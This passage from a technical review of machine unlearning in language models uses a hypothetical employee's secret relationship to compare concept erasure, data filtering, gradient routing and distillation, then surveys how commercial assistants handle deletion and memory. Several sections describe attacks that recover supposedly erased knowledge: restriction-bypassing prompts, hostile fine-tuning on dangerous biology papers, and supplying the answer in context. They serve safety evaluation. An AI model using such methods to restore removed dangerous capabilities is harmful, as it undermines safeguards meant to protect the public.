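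where $\beta = \Pr(W=1 \mid Z=1)-\Pr(W=1 \mid Z=0)$. LEACE requires the left-hand side to be zero. If tubes and collapsed lungs go together, $\beta$ is not zero, so $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ would have to be equal, and no linear classifier could then detect the collapsed lung. An eraser that keeps the diagnosis must therefore leave a linear trace of the tube either across all patients or among patients with the same diagnosis.

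The experiments are consistent with this. After LEACE, an attack on the X-ray representations as a whole did worse than guessing the tube from the diagnosis, so an ordinary audit would have found nothing wrong. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, the tube was still detectable. In the BERT experiment, LEACE reduced the gap between men and women in how reliably the classifier recognised their professions from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the edited representations brought it back up to 0.158. The same effect may explain this, because equal averages for women and men overall do not imply equal averages within each profession.

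The remedy from He et al. removes only the differences within each diagnosis. It restores most of the lost accuracy, but anyone can still guess the tube from the diagnosis. If $W$ is a shared week off and $Z$ is being a couple, this remedy would keep the leave calendar intact, and the shared week would still be evidence that Dana and Lee are a couple.

To use any of these linear erasers, the company would have to collect many pairs of colleagues and label which ones are couples. The edit would then remove "couple" from the representations of every pair, including two employees who had announced their wedding. It also leaves the model's original parameters unchanged, so anyone with a copy of them could run the model without the edit.

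### Parameters tied to a concept

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for concepts in the parameters themselves. Each layer of a language model contains a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$o = \sum_j m_j v_j.$$

The vectors $v_j$ are parameters, and the text determines the weights $m_j$. Multiplying a vector by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next token shows how strongly the vector promotes each token in the vocabulary. One vector in Llama 2 7B strongly promotes "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "wand" and "magic".

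The model has 352,256 such vectors. Hong and colleagues discarded 30% of them with a numerical filter, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector pointed to one topic, and reviewed the best candidates by hand. They then added random noise to each candidate and kept it only if the model's answers about that concept changed substantially while its answers about other concepts stayed similar. This left 105 vectors in Llama 2 and 180 in OLMo 7B, another open model, for concepts such as Netflix, UFOs and the Olympic Games. The resulting benchmark is called ConceptVectors.

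They then applied standard unlearning methods to the concepts and compared the vectors before and after. They also tested MEMIT, which edits facts in a few chosen layers, and Needle, which adds noise directly to the concept's vector. The table gives results for Llama 2. Its last two columns show overlap with the original model's answers, where 1 means identical.

| Method | Top tokens shared with the original vector | Cosine similarity to the original vector | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
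|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| MEMIT, set to make answers uncertain | 0.813 | 0.964 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Needle | 0.058 | 0.194 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU drastically changed the model's answers but barely changed the vectors. Hong and colleagues conclude that these methods suppress knowledge without erasing it. The similarity scores alone don't strongly support this conclusion, because fine-tuning spreads small changes over billions of parameters and would leave almost any single vector nearly the same. There is also no retrained model for comparison, and even if there were one, its vectors would differ from the original ones for reasons unrelated to the concept.

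Prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions provide better evidence. Hong and colleagues used them to ask about ten concepts chosen for their especially distinct vectors. In a model unlearned with a preference-based method, one automatic attack raised the average weight on the concept's vector from 1.42 to 2.92, above the original model's 2.50 under ordinary questions. The attack also raised the weight in the original model, to 4.02, so it does not specifically undo unlearning, but it shows that the unlearned model could still use the vector.

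Needle, by contrast, destroyed the vector and barely affected other concepts, but the model's answers about the target still overlapped with the original ones by 0.532. Stronger settings worked much better on the ten selected concepts. Even under hostile prompts, the overlap for answers about the target stayed below about 0.05 in Llama 2, while answers about other concepts kept an overlap of 0.7 to 0.8.

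This is the best evidence that an engineer can sometimes remove a concept, but the way the vectors were chosen favours Needle. Hong and colleagues kept only vectors for which adding noise damaged the model's answers about the concept but not its other answers, and Needle adds the same kind of noise. They acknowledge that the vectors are only part of what the model stores about a concept, that other parts may lie outside the MLP blocks, and that some concepts may have no vector of their own. They regard changing these vectors as necessary but not sufficient for thorough unlearning. They also expect rarer knowledge to be harder to find, and "Pigeon" is among the rarest things in a company's messages.

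It is difficult to verify where a model stores something. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that nobody knows the true location of knowledge in an ordinary model, so a test that treats one localisation method's output as the correct answer measures only agreement with that method. It also cites evidence that targeting the parameters these methods select does not explain why unlearning succeeds. *LACUNA* avoids the circularity by choosing where the knowledge will be stored before the model learns it, which is possible in a testbed but too late for a model already trained on the threads.

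### Using the model's own judgement

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) does not require a vector for the concept. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, use the fact that a language model can judge what kind of writer probably produced a text. They place one of two sentences before a text about biological weapons. The first, $c_-$, says that an expert wrote it, and the second, $c_+$, that a novice did. They then train the model towards the probabilities

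$$p_{\mathrm{new}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{p(x_t \mid c_+, x_{<t})}{p(x_t \mid c_-, x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}.$$

Words more typical of a novice than an expert become more probable, and words typical of an expert become less probable. The exponent $\eta$ controls the strength of this change. Gandikota and colleagues set it to 500, which greatly amplifies small differences. For example, a word that is only 1% less likely from the novice than from the expert has its weight multiplied by $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

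A second part of the training keeps the model's predictions on other text unchanged. Without it, Zephyr 7B's score on MMLU fell from 58.5% to 23.6%, which is no better than guessing. A third part keeps the model's output fluent when someone asks about the erased subject, though larger models did not need it. The table shows accuracy on MMLU and on WMDP, a set of four-choice questions about dangerous knowledge in biology and computer security. Guessing gives 25% on both.

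| Model | State | Biology | Computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Original | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | After RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | After ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Original | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | After RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | After ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% |
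| Qwen 2.5 32B | Original | 82.7% | 61.8% | 80.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | After ELM | 32.7% | 27.5% | 78.8% |

ELM brought accuracy close to random guessing in every model and lowered MMLU scores by about two points. It was clearly better than RMU on Llama 3 but about equal on Zephyr. Linear classifiers trained on Zephyr's internal representations could no longer identify the right answers at any layer, which suggests that ELM changed more than the model's output. Retraining Zephyr on the forget set raised its biology score to 42.2%, still well below its original score.

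The results were weaker for the Harry Potter books. Accuracy in Llama 2 7B fell from 66.4% to 38.3%, so the model either retained much of the knowledge or could still guess many answers. Gandikota and colleagues report some loss on subjects close to the target and call deeply interconnected concepts the most significant challenge. The fluent answers could also be odd. When prompted about a protein of the Epstein–Barr virus, the unlearned Zephyr switched to computer viruses and then produced text questioning what "the novice writer" really knew, although nothing would lead a model that had never been trained on text about the virus to mention a novice.

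ELM is appealing for Dana because its two sentences could describe the secret directly. One would describe a writer who knows that Dana and Lee are a couple, and the other a writer who doesn't. The company could apply them to the six threads without marking any words as clues. But both writers would report the hot water and the plumber in much the same way, so the model would judge them only slightly differently. With an exponent of 500, even accidental differences would affect the training. Training could also make the model worse at reporting the threads, or teach it to change the subject whenever the two names come up.

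### Why concepts overlap

A model usually needs to represent far more features than its representations have dimensions, so it gives many features overlapping directions. This is called superposition. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) applies this to people and things. If two of them have representations that point in similar directions, an update that changes the first also shifts the second, even if nobody asked to unlearn the second.

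Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, worked out the cost in a small network that compresses 16 features into four dimensions and then reconstructs them. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the directions of features A and B. A linear edit that removes B completely and keeps A exactly must amplify some other input by a factor of at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

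The factor is 1 for unrelated directions, about 2.3 at $\rho = 0.9$ and about 7 at $\rho = 0.99$. If A and B lie on the same line, no such edit exists. When Samanta and colleagues placed A and B in opposite directions on one line, LEACE made B undetectable to the output but raised the error on A from 0.020 to 0.044.

They could also train only the part of the network that reads out B. The error on A then stayed the same and B's output fell almost to zero, but restoring a single number, the bias of B's output, recovered much of the network's ability to detect B. Detection rose from 0.505 to 0.815, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When training could also change the earlier part of the network, recovery failed, although more flexible classifiers still found traces of B. This is a toy model, but it reproduces the choice between removing a concept, which damages other abilities, and suppressing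 it, which somebody can reverse.

Overlap also affects unlearning in full-sized models. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) applied RMU to Zephyr 7B with two retain sets. With general Wikipedia text, average accuracy on the dangerous questions fell from 54.7% to 28.4%, and MMLU ended at 56.9%. With harmless text from the same fields as the dangerous questions, accuracy fell only to 44.8%, and MMLU ended lower, at 51.9%. The paper's own method, which concentrates on features that are more active for the forget set, reduced accuracy to 37.7% with the same-field text, which only partly solves the problem.

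Superposition arises partly because a model has to fit many features into limited space, so a larger model might give two unrelated features separate directions. More capacity would not help when two concepts share features because their meanings overlap. Dana wants to remove the link between two names and the general idea of a couple, but the model still needs that idea to understand novels, tax forms and every other couple in the office.

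### Stored in advance or computed when asked

That link may not exist until somebody asks a question. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) examined sentences such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". A model can complete this one by recalling the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then his mother. Wonder is the bridge between the two facts, though the sentence never names him. The researchers measured how strongly the model's internal representations pointed to the bridge. In the later layers, an indirect mention of the bridge strengthened this signal in about 70% of cases, compared with the roughly 50% expected from an irrelevant change.

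There was weaker evidence that models complete the whole chain by also using the bridge to find the answer. The evidence was strong for up to 23% of question types, where it appeared in more than 80% of cases, but the average across all types did not suggest that models use this route very often. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes later studies in which a model recalled the bridge correctly but its higher layers often failed to use it. A model can therefore store two facts without storing the conclusion that follows from them or reliably producing it.

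Fine-tuning experiments suggest instead that an inferred fact can be attached to a name before any question is asked. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* examined copies of Gemma 3 12B that had inferred a hidden fact from scattered training examples, including the coded cities. Fine-tuning only one layer in effect added a single vector to the model's representations. When the researchers trained such a vector directly and added it only where the code name appeared, the model answered questions about the city about as well as a fine-tuned one.

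It is too early to expect the same for Dana and Lee. Each of those training sets concerned one hidden fact, and when fine-tuning could change every layer, the models hardly inferred the cities. Separate training runs on the same arithmetic rule also produced vectors that pointed in clearly different directions, so finding the vector in one model would not show where to look in another.

If the model stores the relationship, the company could compare the model before and after training on the messages, look for a change attached to the two names, and subtract it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) suggests editing the stage at which a model looks up a fact, because editing the later stage that extracts the answer may leave the fact available by another route. But the six threads would remain, and the model might still infer the relationship from them.

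If the model computes the relationship only when asked, there is no stored conclusion to find. The company would have to remove the threads or weaken the steps that combine them. The model could also do both to some degree, storing a weak association between the names and strengthening it when a question involves their relationship.

To help decide between these cases, the company could train a classifier to recognise couples from the model's representations of other pairs of people, then apply it while the model reads a neutral sentence such as "Dana sent Lee the spreadsheet". A strong signal would suggest that the model already represents them as a couple, though a flexible enough classifier might be inferring this itself from traces of the threads. Without a signal, the company still could not conclude that Dana's secret was safe, because the model might infer the relationship when somebody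 asked who could let the plumber in.

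## Training runs that leave the evidence out

The methods described so far all try to remove something from a finished model. A developer could instead keep the unwanted material out during training, or confine it to a part of the model that is easy to delete afterwards. This usually requires deciding what to target before training, and then doing a full training run. For topics that someone can recognise in the data, this approach has given much more durable results than repairing a finished model.

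### Filtering documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, after filtering the documents in two stages:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from 24,453 scientific papers on dangerous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 91% of the total, passed without further checks.
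2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and removed those it rated as dangerous.

A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document containing two or more of the terms. Even the full two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

The table shows the results for four combinations. The four-choice questions exclude any that other models could answer from the options alone. For the next column, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Guessing gives 25% on all three tests.

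| Filter in the main stage of training | Filter in the final stage | Four-choice questions | Answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Terms only | Terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Terms only | Terms and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Terms and classifier | Terms and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

Filtering the training data brought the models' accuracy close to chance when they rated each answer separately, with little loss of general knowledge. Their accuracy stayed well above chance on the four-choice questions, perhaps because some of those questions still contained clues to their answers.

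The larger difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the models the missing material. Most safeguards added after training fail within a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the dangerous papers. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's representations of dangerous text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good data than computing power, since the study's dangerous-knowledge datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

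This filter depended on thousands of papers that experts had already identified as dangerous. The company has no such collection for Dana and Lee. It might build a substitute from the messages of employees who are openly together, and a classifier trained on those might well flag "Pigeon". But the classifier would assess each message separately, so it would miss clues that are meaningful only in combination.

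The resistance to hostile training also matters less to Dana than to someone worried about weapons, because the main threat to her is a colleague asking an ordinary question rather than an attacker retraining the model. Routine updates are a threat too, because new office messages, unlike Wikipedia articles, can contain new clues.

### What the remaining data can teach

A filter removes only the data its developers thought to look for. Bogen and colleagues use CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model, to show how much this can miss. Its developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which excluded unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse but left in people's own photographs, some from places such as Disney World. When a user typed "Mickey Mouse", the model still produced a recognisable Mickey Mouse.

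CommonCanvas's developers filtered by licence and did not try to remove Mickey Mouse, so the example doesn't show that filtering fails. A holiday photograph can pass a licence filter with Mickey Mouse in the background. A program that recognises him could probably find most of the remaining pictures. No such program exists for the relationship between Dana and Lee. Like the holiday photographs, every message between them is in the data for another reason and only happens to contain evidence of the relationship.

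Language models can also learn from short fragments of text in documents about other things. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. The paper therefore filters single tokens rather than whole documents, using medicine as the test subject. The medical tokens either stay in the text, but the model isn't trained to predict them, or are replaced with a placeholder. With placeholders, the largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

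Token filtering would let Dana's company hide "Pigeon" and keep the rest of that message, but it would not help with the leave dates, which are both a clue and information the company needs.

Even a perfect filter for one subject leaves the neighbouring subjects in place. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, point out that a model might learn enough from general biology to help with a weapon, even if no training document discussed weapons. A filter broad enough to prevent this could leave the model useless for biology. The scores of O'Brien and colleagues' models suggest that they inferred little about weapons this way, but those models were weak even for their size, and a more capable one might infer more from the same data.

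Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies later. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, each accompanied by the summary of a paper that contained the answer. The filtered models answered well, which is the "ununlearning" that Shumailov and colleagues had described. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, until the researchers also fine-tuned the models on the dangerous papers. No defence they tried withstood both attacks together.

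O'Brien and colleagues also mixed false versions of the dangerous papers into the last stage of training. This brought no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' test scores. They suspect that the false papers taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better. An invented hotel booking is a much simpler lie than a false virology paper, so the result is only a mild warning for Dana's company.

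### Suppressing a topic while the model learns

Filtering removes a subject from the training data but doesn't teach the model how to handle it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also explicitly train the model against the subject. They removed the most medical documents from a training corpus, a fifth of its tokens, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. Gradient ascent tends to ruin a finished model, but here it did little general damage, perhaps because the ordinary steps in between could repair the model.

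They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At about one billion parameters, the model trained with document filtering needed 0.10 million tokens, or 0.15 million if RMU was applied after training. The model trained with token filtering needed 0.23 million. The model trained with suppression needed 2.09 million, about twenty times as many as with document filtering. This advantage grew with model size, from a factor of three in the smallest model.

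This is a large relative gain on a small base. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's training data. By the end of a longer attack, the suppressed model had also lost its lead over token filtering on medical questions. Suppression did somewhat more damage than document filtering to biology, the closest subject the model was meant to keep.

This method is appealing in Dana's case because the company would not have to suppress the evidence itself. It could train on all six threads and regularly apply gradient ascent to the sentence "Dana and Lee are a couple". If models draw such conclusions during training, as they did with the coded cities, this might stop the model from drawing this one. Glarou and Jaggi did not test anything like this, since they suppressed a subject whose documents they had mostly removed. The model would also still have learned the contents of the threads and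 could combine them when asked.

### Confining a topic to parameters that can be deleted

Gradient routing lets a model learn the unwanted topic but controls where in the network it does so. The developer reserves part of the network for the topic and blocks certain updates depending on the training example. Wybitul and colleagues used this kind of training to separate biology from other subjects in their study of collateral loss. REM uses disposable neurons for a similar purpose after training.

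Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They used just 20 tokens as labels, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", and routed what the model learned from predicting them to a reserved group of neurons. Deleting these neurons damaged the model's predictions on all text, so they repaired the model with 32 steps of ordinary training. They then tried to restore the topic by training on two documents about dangerous biology. The loss on other such documents stayed 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. The gap was almost as large when they excluded the 20 tokens from the loss, so the deletion had removed more than the model's knowledge of those words.

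Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, present a stricter version, selective gradient masking. It treats three kinds of training data differently:

| Training data | What the method does | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted topic | Sets the updates to all other parameters to zero | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as harmless | Switches the reserved parameters off while the model reads the text | Only the others |
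| Unlabelled | Trains as usual | All |

The middle row teaches the model to manage without the reserved parameters. After training, the developer sets these to zero.

Shilov and colleagues used the method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved 64 of 4,096 MLP units and one of 32 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, for biology. At any given level of general ability, the resulting model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data. The method needed 5 to 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general ability.

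Restoring biology knowledge to its original level took fine-tuning this model on 92 million tokens of biology articles, compared with 13 million for a model unlearned with RMU. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles as well needed 92 million. The method therefore resisted hostile training about as well as good filtering did. Some of that resistance may reflect a slightly weaker model, because a filtered model whose training was stopped early, at the same general ability, relearned just as slowly in the later part of the test.

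The strict filter discarded every article on medicine. Masking's real advantage is that it let the model learn medicine from those articles while picking up less of the biology in them. Dana's company similarly wants a model to learn the travel records from a thread without learning what they imply about two people.

But the company would have to reserve the parameters before training, and Dana's request arrives afterwards. Even if it did reserve them, it would have to decide which text to send there. If it sent the six threads, it would again lose the leave dates and the panel. If it sent only a sentence stating the relationship, the threads would train the rest of the model as usual.

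### Training a fresh model on the unlearned model's outputs

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of an existing one, the teacher. For each position in a text, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_S) = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big).$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the two models' probabilities, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when they agree. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs. If an unlearned teacher's parameters still contain information that never appears in its outputs, a student that starts from random parameters should not acquire it.

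In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first trained a small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, which stood in for a model retrained without the Korean data. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two agreed almost perfectly, even on Korean text. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A randomly initialised student trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean as slowly as the English-only model. Matching a retrained model's outputs almost perfectly therefore doesn't prove that the unwanted knowledge has been removed.

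In practice there is no retrained model to copy, so the researchers used ordinary unlearning methods to produce the teacher. The students again resisted relearning far better than their teachers, but the result depended on the quality of the teacher. In an arithmetic test, the model had to forget multiplication and division, but RMU also damaged addition and subtraction, and distilling from that model worked less well.

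A cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the unlearned model instead of starting again from nothing:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

$N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its size. With $\alpha = 0.6$, each parameter keeps 40% of its value, and distillation then repairs the damage. A higher $\alpha$ makes the unlearning more robust, but the repair requires more computing power. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80% of the computing power that retraining took and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

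UNDO worked less well on Gemma 2 2B, a ready-made model from Google. It made the removal of dangerous knowledge more durable but lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88%, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. The researchers attribute this to the short distillation, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

Distillation may not solve Dana's problem. It drops information that the teacher stores but no longer outputs, such as a conclusion about someone. But the company wants the teacher to keep answering questions about leave, travel and the promotion panel, so the student will learn those facts from its answers, along with any slight tendency to mention Lee in answers about Dana.

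### Whether imperfect labels are enough

Filtering, routing and distillation from an unlearned teacher all start with someone labeling the relevant data, but there is good evidence that the labels don't need to be complete.

Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict those that mentioned forests or trees. When they labelled only some of these stories, gradient routing removed more of that ability than filtering did, though it also damaged the model's predictions on other stories. They attribute the stronger removal to absorption, in which the labelled stories build features for the topic in the reserved neurons. Those features also help to predict the unlabelled stories, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to one position in the model's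 representations, and that position also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Florida.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much gets past the reserved parameters. They trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted topic, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was therefore

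$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%.$$

With plain filtering, leakage would be 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from any text the filter misses. Leakage fell as models grew, although the largest model in this test had only 64 million parameters.

Filters can tolerate poor labels in a different way. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a weak classifier still worked well when set to flag more text, including some harmless material, as long as the researchers had enough computing power for training.

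Dana's case has an advantage here. Inferring her secret takes several clues, so the company does not need to find them all. Suppose a filter finds each of the six threads with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. About 90% of the time, it will leave two threads or fewer, and on the earlier figures two threads raise the probability of the relationship to only 8%.

It still needs a filter that finds most of the clues, and nothing in these experiments suggests how to build one. Absorption works because unlabelled Spanish looks like labelled Spanish, and the six threads have no such resemblance. When the clues look like everything else, flagging more text also removes more harmless text. Shilov and colleagues note that when a biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* was set to catch 98% of the dangerous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. If a filter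 for Dana wrongly flagged 5% of 100,000 office messages, the company would lose 5,000 messages to remove six threads.

The labels could come from a model instead of people. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that labeling each document by its influence on the target, relative to its influence on everything else, might work better than labeling it by subject. The company could write down that Dana and Lee are a couple and search for the messages that make this sentence more probable. That might even turn up a seventh thread that nobody had noticed. But it would work only if the model had already begun to connect the messages.

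A filter that leaves out every staff message needs no clues. O'Brien and colleagues describe a related setup in which a provider keeps sensitive knowledge in a separate database and lets the model consult it only for trusted users. Dana's company could likewise train its assistant on public text and let it look up only the messages that the person asking is allowed to read. The parameters would then contain nothing about Dana and Lee, but anyone with access to all six threads could still have the assistant combine the threads.

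## Inferred information in deployed systems and in law

Some commercial assistants already look up a user's messages when needed instead of training on them. For example, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can read a Gmail account once its owner connects it. If the owner later wants the assistant to forget something, the information may be in several places, and deleting it from one often leaves it in the others.

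### What deletion removes

A deleted ChatGPT conversation disappears from the user's account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company may keep a chat longer if security or legal obligations require it, or if it has already removed the link between the chat and the user.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30 days for its assistant, Claude. According to the same page, Anthropic does not train future models on a deleted chat, but the data remain in models already trained and in training runs under way. If the user had agreed to training, the company may also keep a copy without the user's identity for up to five years. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) reports a similar limit for ChatGPT, where opting out of training applies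 only to new chats.

Google employs people to review some Gemini chats. It disconnects these chats from the user's account, which hides the user's identity from reviewers. As a result, under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, the chats stay in storage for up to three years even if the user deletes them. Disconnecting chats from accounts may not hide the user's identity completely. IBTimes UK reports that the contractors who review ChatGPT conversations can get additional context from memory summaries, even without usernames.

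OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that deleting a chat does not delete the memories ChatGPT saved from it, and deleting a memory does not remove the information from the chat. OpenAI may keep a log of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

Disconnecting a mailbox from ChatGPT stops the assistant from reading it in future, but existing chats and memories remain, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. Google tells users who want Gemini to forget something from a connected app to both delete every chat that contains the information and disconnect the app. Otherwise, Gemini may find the information again in whichever source is left.

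None of these instructions mentions unlearning. Anthropic says it has limited ability to find one individual's personal data in its original training material because it does not link the data to particular people. It invites anyone whose data appear in an answer to send details such as the prompt and a screenshot, and says it uses techniques to make such answers less likely. Companies may use unlearning without mentioning it on their help pages, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not promise people who request erasure that they will change a released model's parameters.

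### Blocking an answer

OpenAI offers to stop personal information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. In *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, the company asks for the details to remove, links to chats in which they appear, proof of identity and precise reasons, such as the information being inaccurate or irrelevant. It then weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. Dana would have a good case on the merits, because she is a private individual and the information is sensitive.

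The form is much less suitable for inferred information. If Dana and Lee's romantic relationship has never appeared in a ChatGPT response, Dana has no chat to link to. She would also have to write down the secret, explain why it should not appear, and attach her identity document. Her request might then be the first record of the relationship.

OpenAI does not explain how it blocks the information. One common method is an output filter, which must contain the secret in some form, like the filter against pictures of Spiderman. The company could store an unreadable, scrambled version of the sentence "Dana and Lee are a couple", but this would catch only that exact sentence. To catch "Lee will be at home, so ask him to let Dana's plumber in", the filter would have to recognise the implication that they are a couple.

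A general rule against discussing private lives avoids this problem. OpenAI already trains its models to decline requests for private information about real people, such as their addresses. But a similar rule about relationships would also stop the assistant from answering harmless questions, such as whether to invite a colleague's husband to the office party.

Neither approach can control what people do with an answer that looks harmless. Bogen and colleagues argue that suppression would have to anticipate how people might use an output in a potentially infinite number of contexts. Suppose a coworker already knows five of the six clues. With the invented figures used earlier, the probability of the relationship is 71%, and an answer about the hotel booking raises it to 88%. A filter that examines only the answer cannot account for what the coworker already knew.

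### Dana's request in an assistant that reads her mail

Suppose Dana forwards her office mail to a personal Gmail account and connects that account to an assistant with a memory. She then asks the assistant to forget that she and Lee are a couple. Products differ, so this example combines features of ChatGPT and Gemini.

A search of the messages finds no statement of the relationship. Dana can delete the messages that contain clues, if she recognises them, but she would lose everything else in them and the company would still have its own copies. Lee's request to stay at home for the plumber went to a different group, so it may not be in her mailbox at all. Google also warns that Gemini may take days to reflect a deletion in Gmail.

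The assistant may use a search index, a prepared list that helps it find messages or files quickly. OpenAI says that connecting a Google account does not automatically create a personal index, although an administrator can have a company's Google Drive files indexed. Other employees can keep using that index after one of them disconnects. If Dana's threads were in such an index, it would contain their words and perhaps a numerical representation of their meaning, but no entry for the relationship. Removing the threads from the index would remove clues to the relationship, but the assistant would also lose access to the leave dates.

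Summaries are the first place the assistant might write the conclusion down. Google advertises that Gemini can offer insights about "your relationships", and its privacy notice lists personalised insights among the data it collects. Google also says that when users connect their mail to AI Mode in Google Search, human reviewers may see inferences drawn from relevant emails. A reviewer could therefore read an inference about Dana and Lee before Dana knew it existed.

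If ChatGPT's memory summary names Lee as Dana's partner, Dana can correct or delete the statement. If the summary doesn't mention the relationship, the assistant may still have inferred it. OpenAI says that the summary may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for it, and an inference about someone's relationship could well be unsuitable. The "Don't mention this again" button makes future references less likely but deletes nothing from the original source.

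Dana can also look through her saved memories. The entry "Lee is Dana's partner" is easy to find and delete, but "Lee brings Dana's laptop to the office when she is ill" is harder to recognise as a problem. Huang and colleagues found, using invented users, that an assistant can reveal a sensitive fact through such everyday records without stating it.

The last place is the model's parameters. OpenAI says that it does not train its general models on data taken directly from connected Google apps, or on anything derived from those data. The exceptions are material that the user pastes into a chat or submits as feedback, and material that ChatGPT includes in its response. Suppose the assistant writes to Dana, "You and your partner Lee are both free in June." This sentence turns the relationship from latent information into observed information, and it may become training data if Dana has left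 the training setting on.

The company can at least delete a written statement before the next training run. Once a model has trained on the statement, Dana cannot check whether the model learned it, and the providers' instructions do not explain how she could remove it.

A deleted conclusion can also return if Dana has kept the messages it was inferred from. Similarly, OpenAI warns that if users turn memory off and on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in their history. A deletion therefore has to remain effective through later use of the system.

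Xu and colleagues propose a test for this. An operator lists the paths by which a target could reappear, the kinds of access people have, and the times at which to check. For every path $p$, kind of access $a$ and time $h$, the system must satisfy

$$V_{p,a,h} \le \epsilon_p, \qquad Q_h \ge \eta, \qquad D_h \le \kappa.$$

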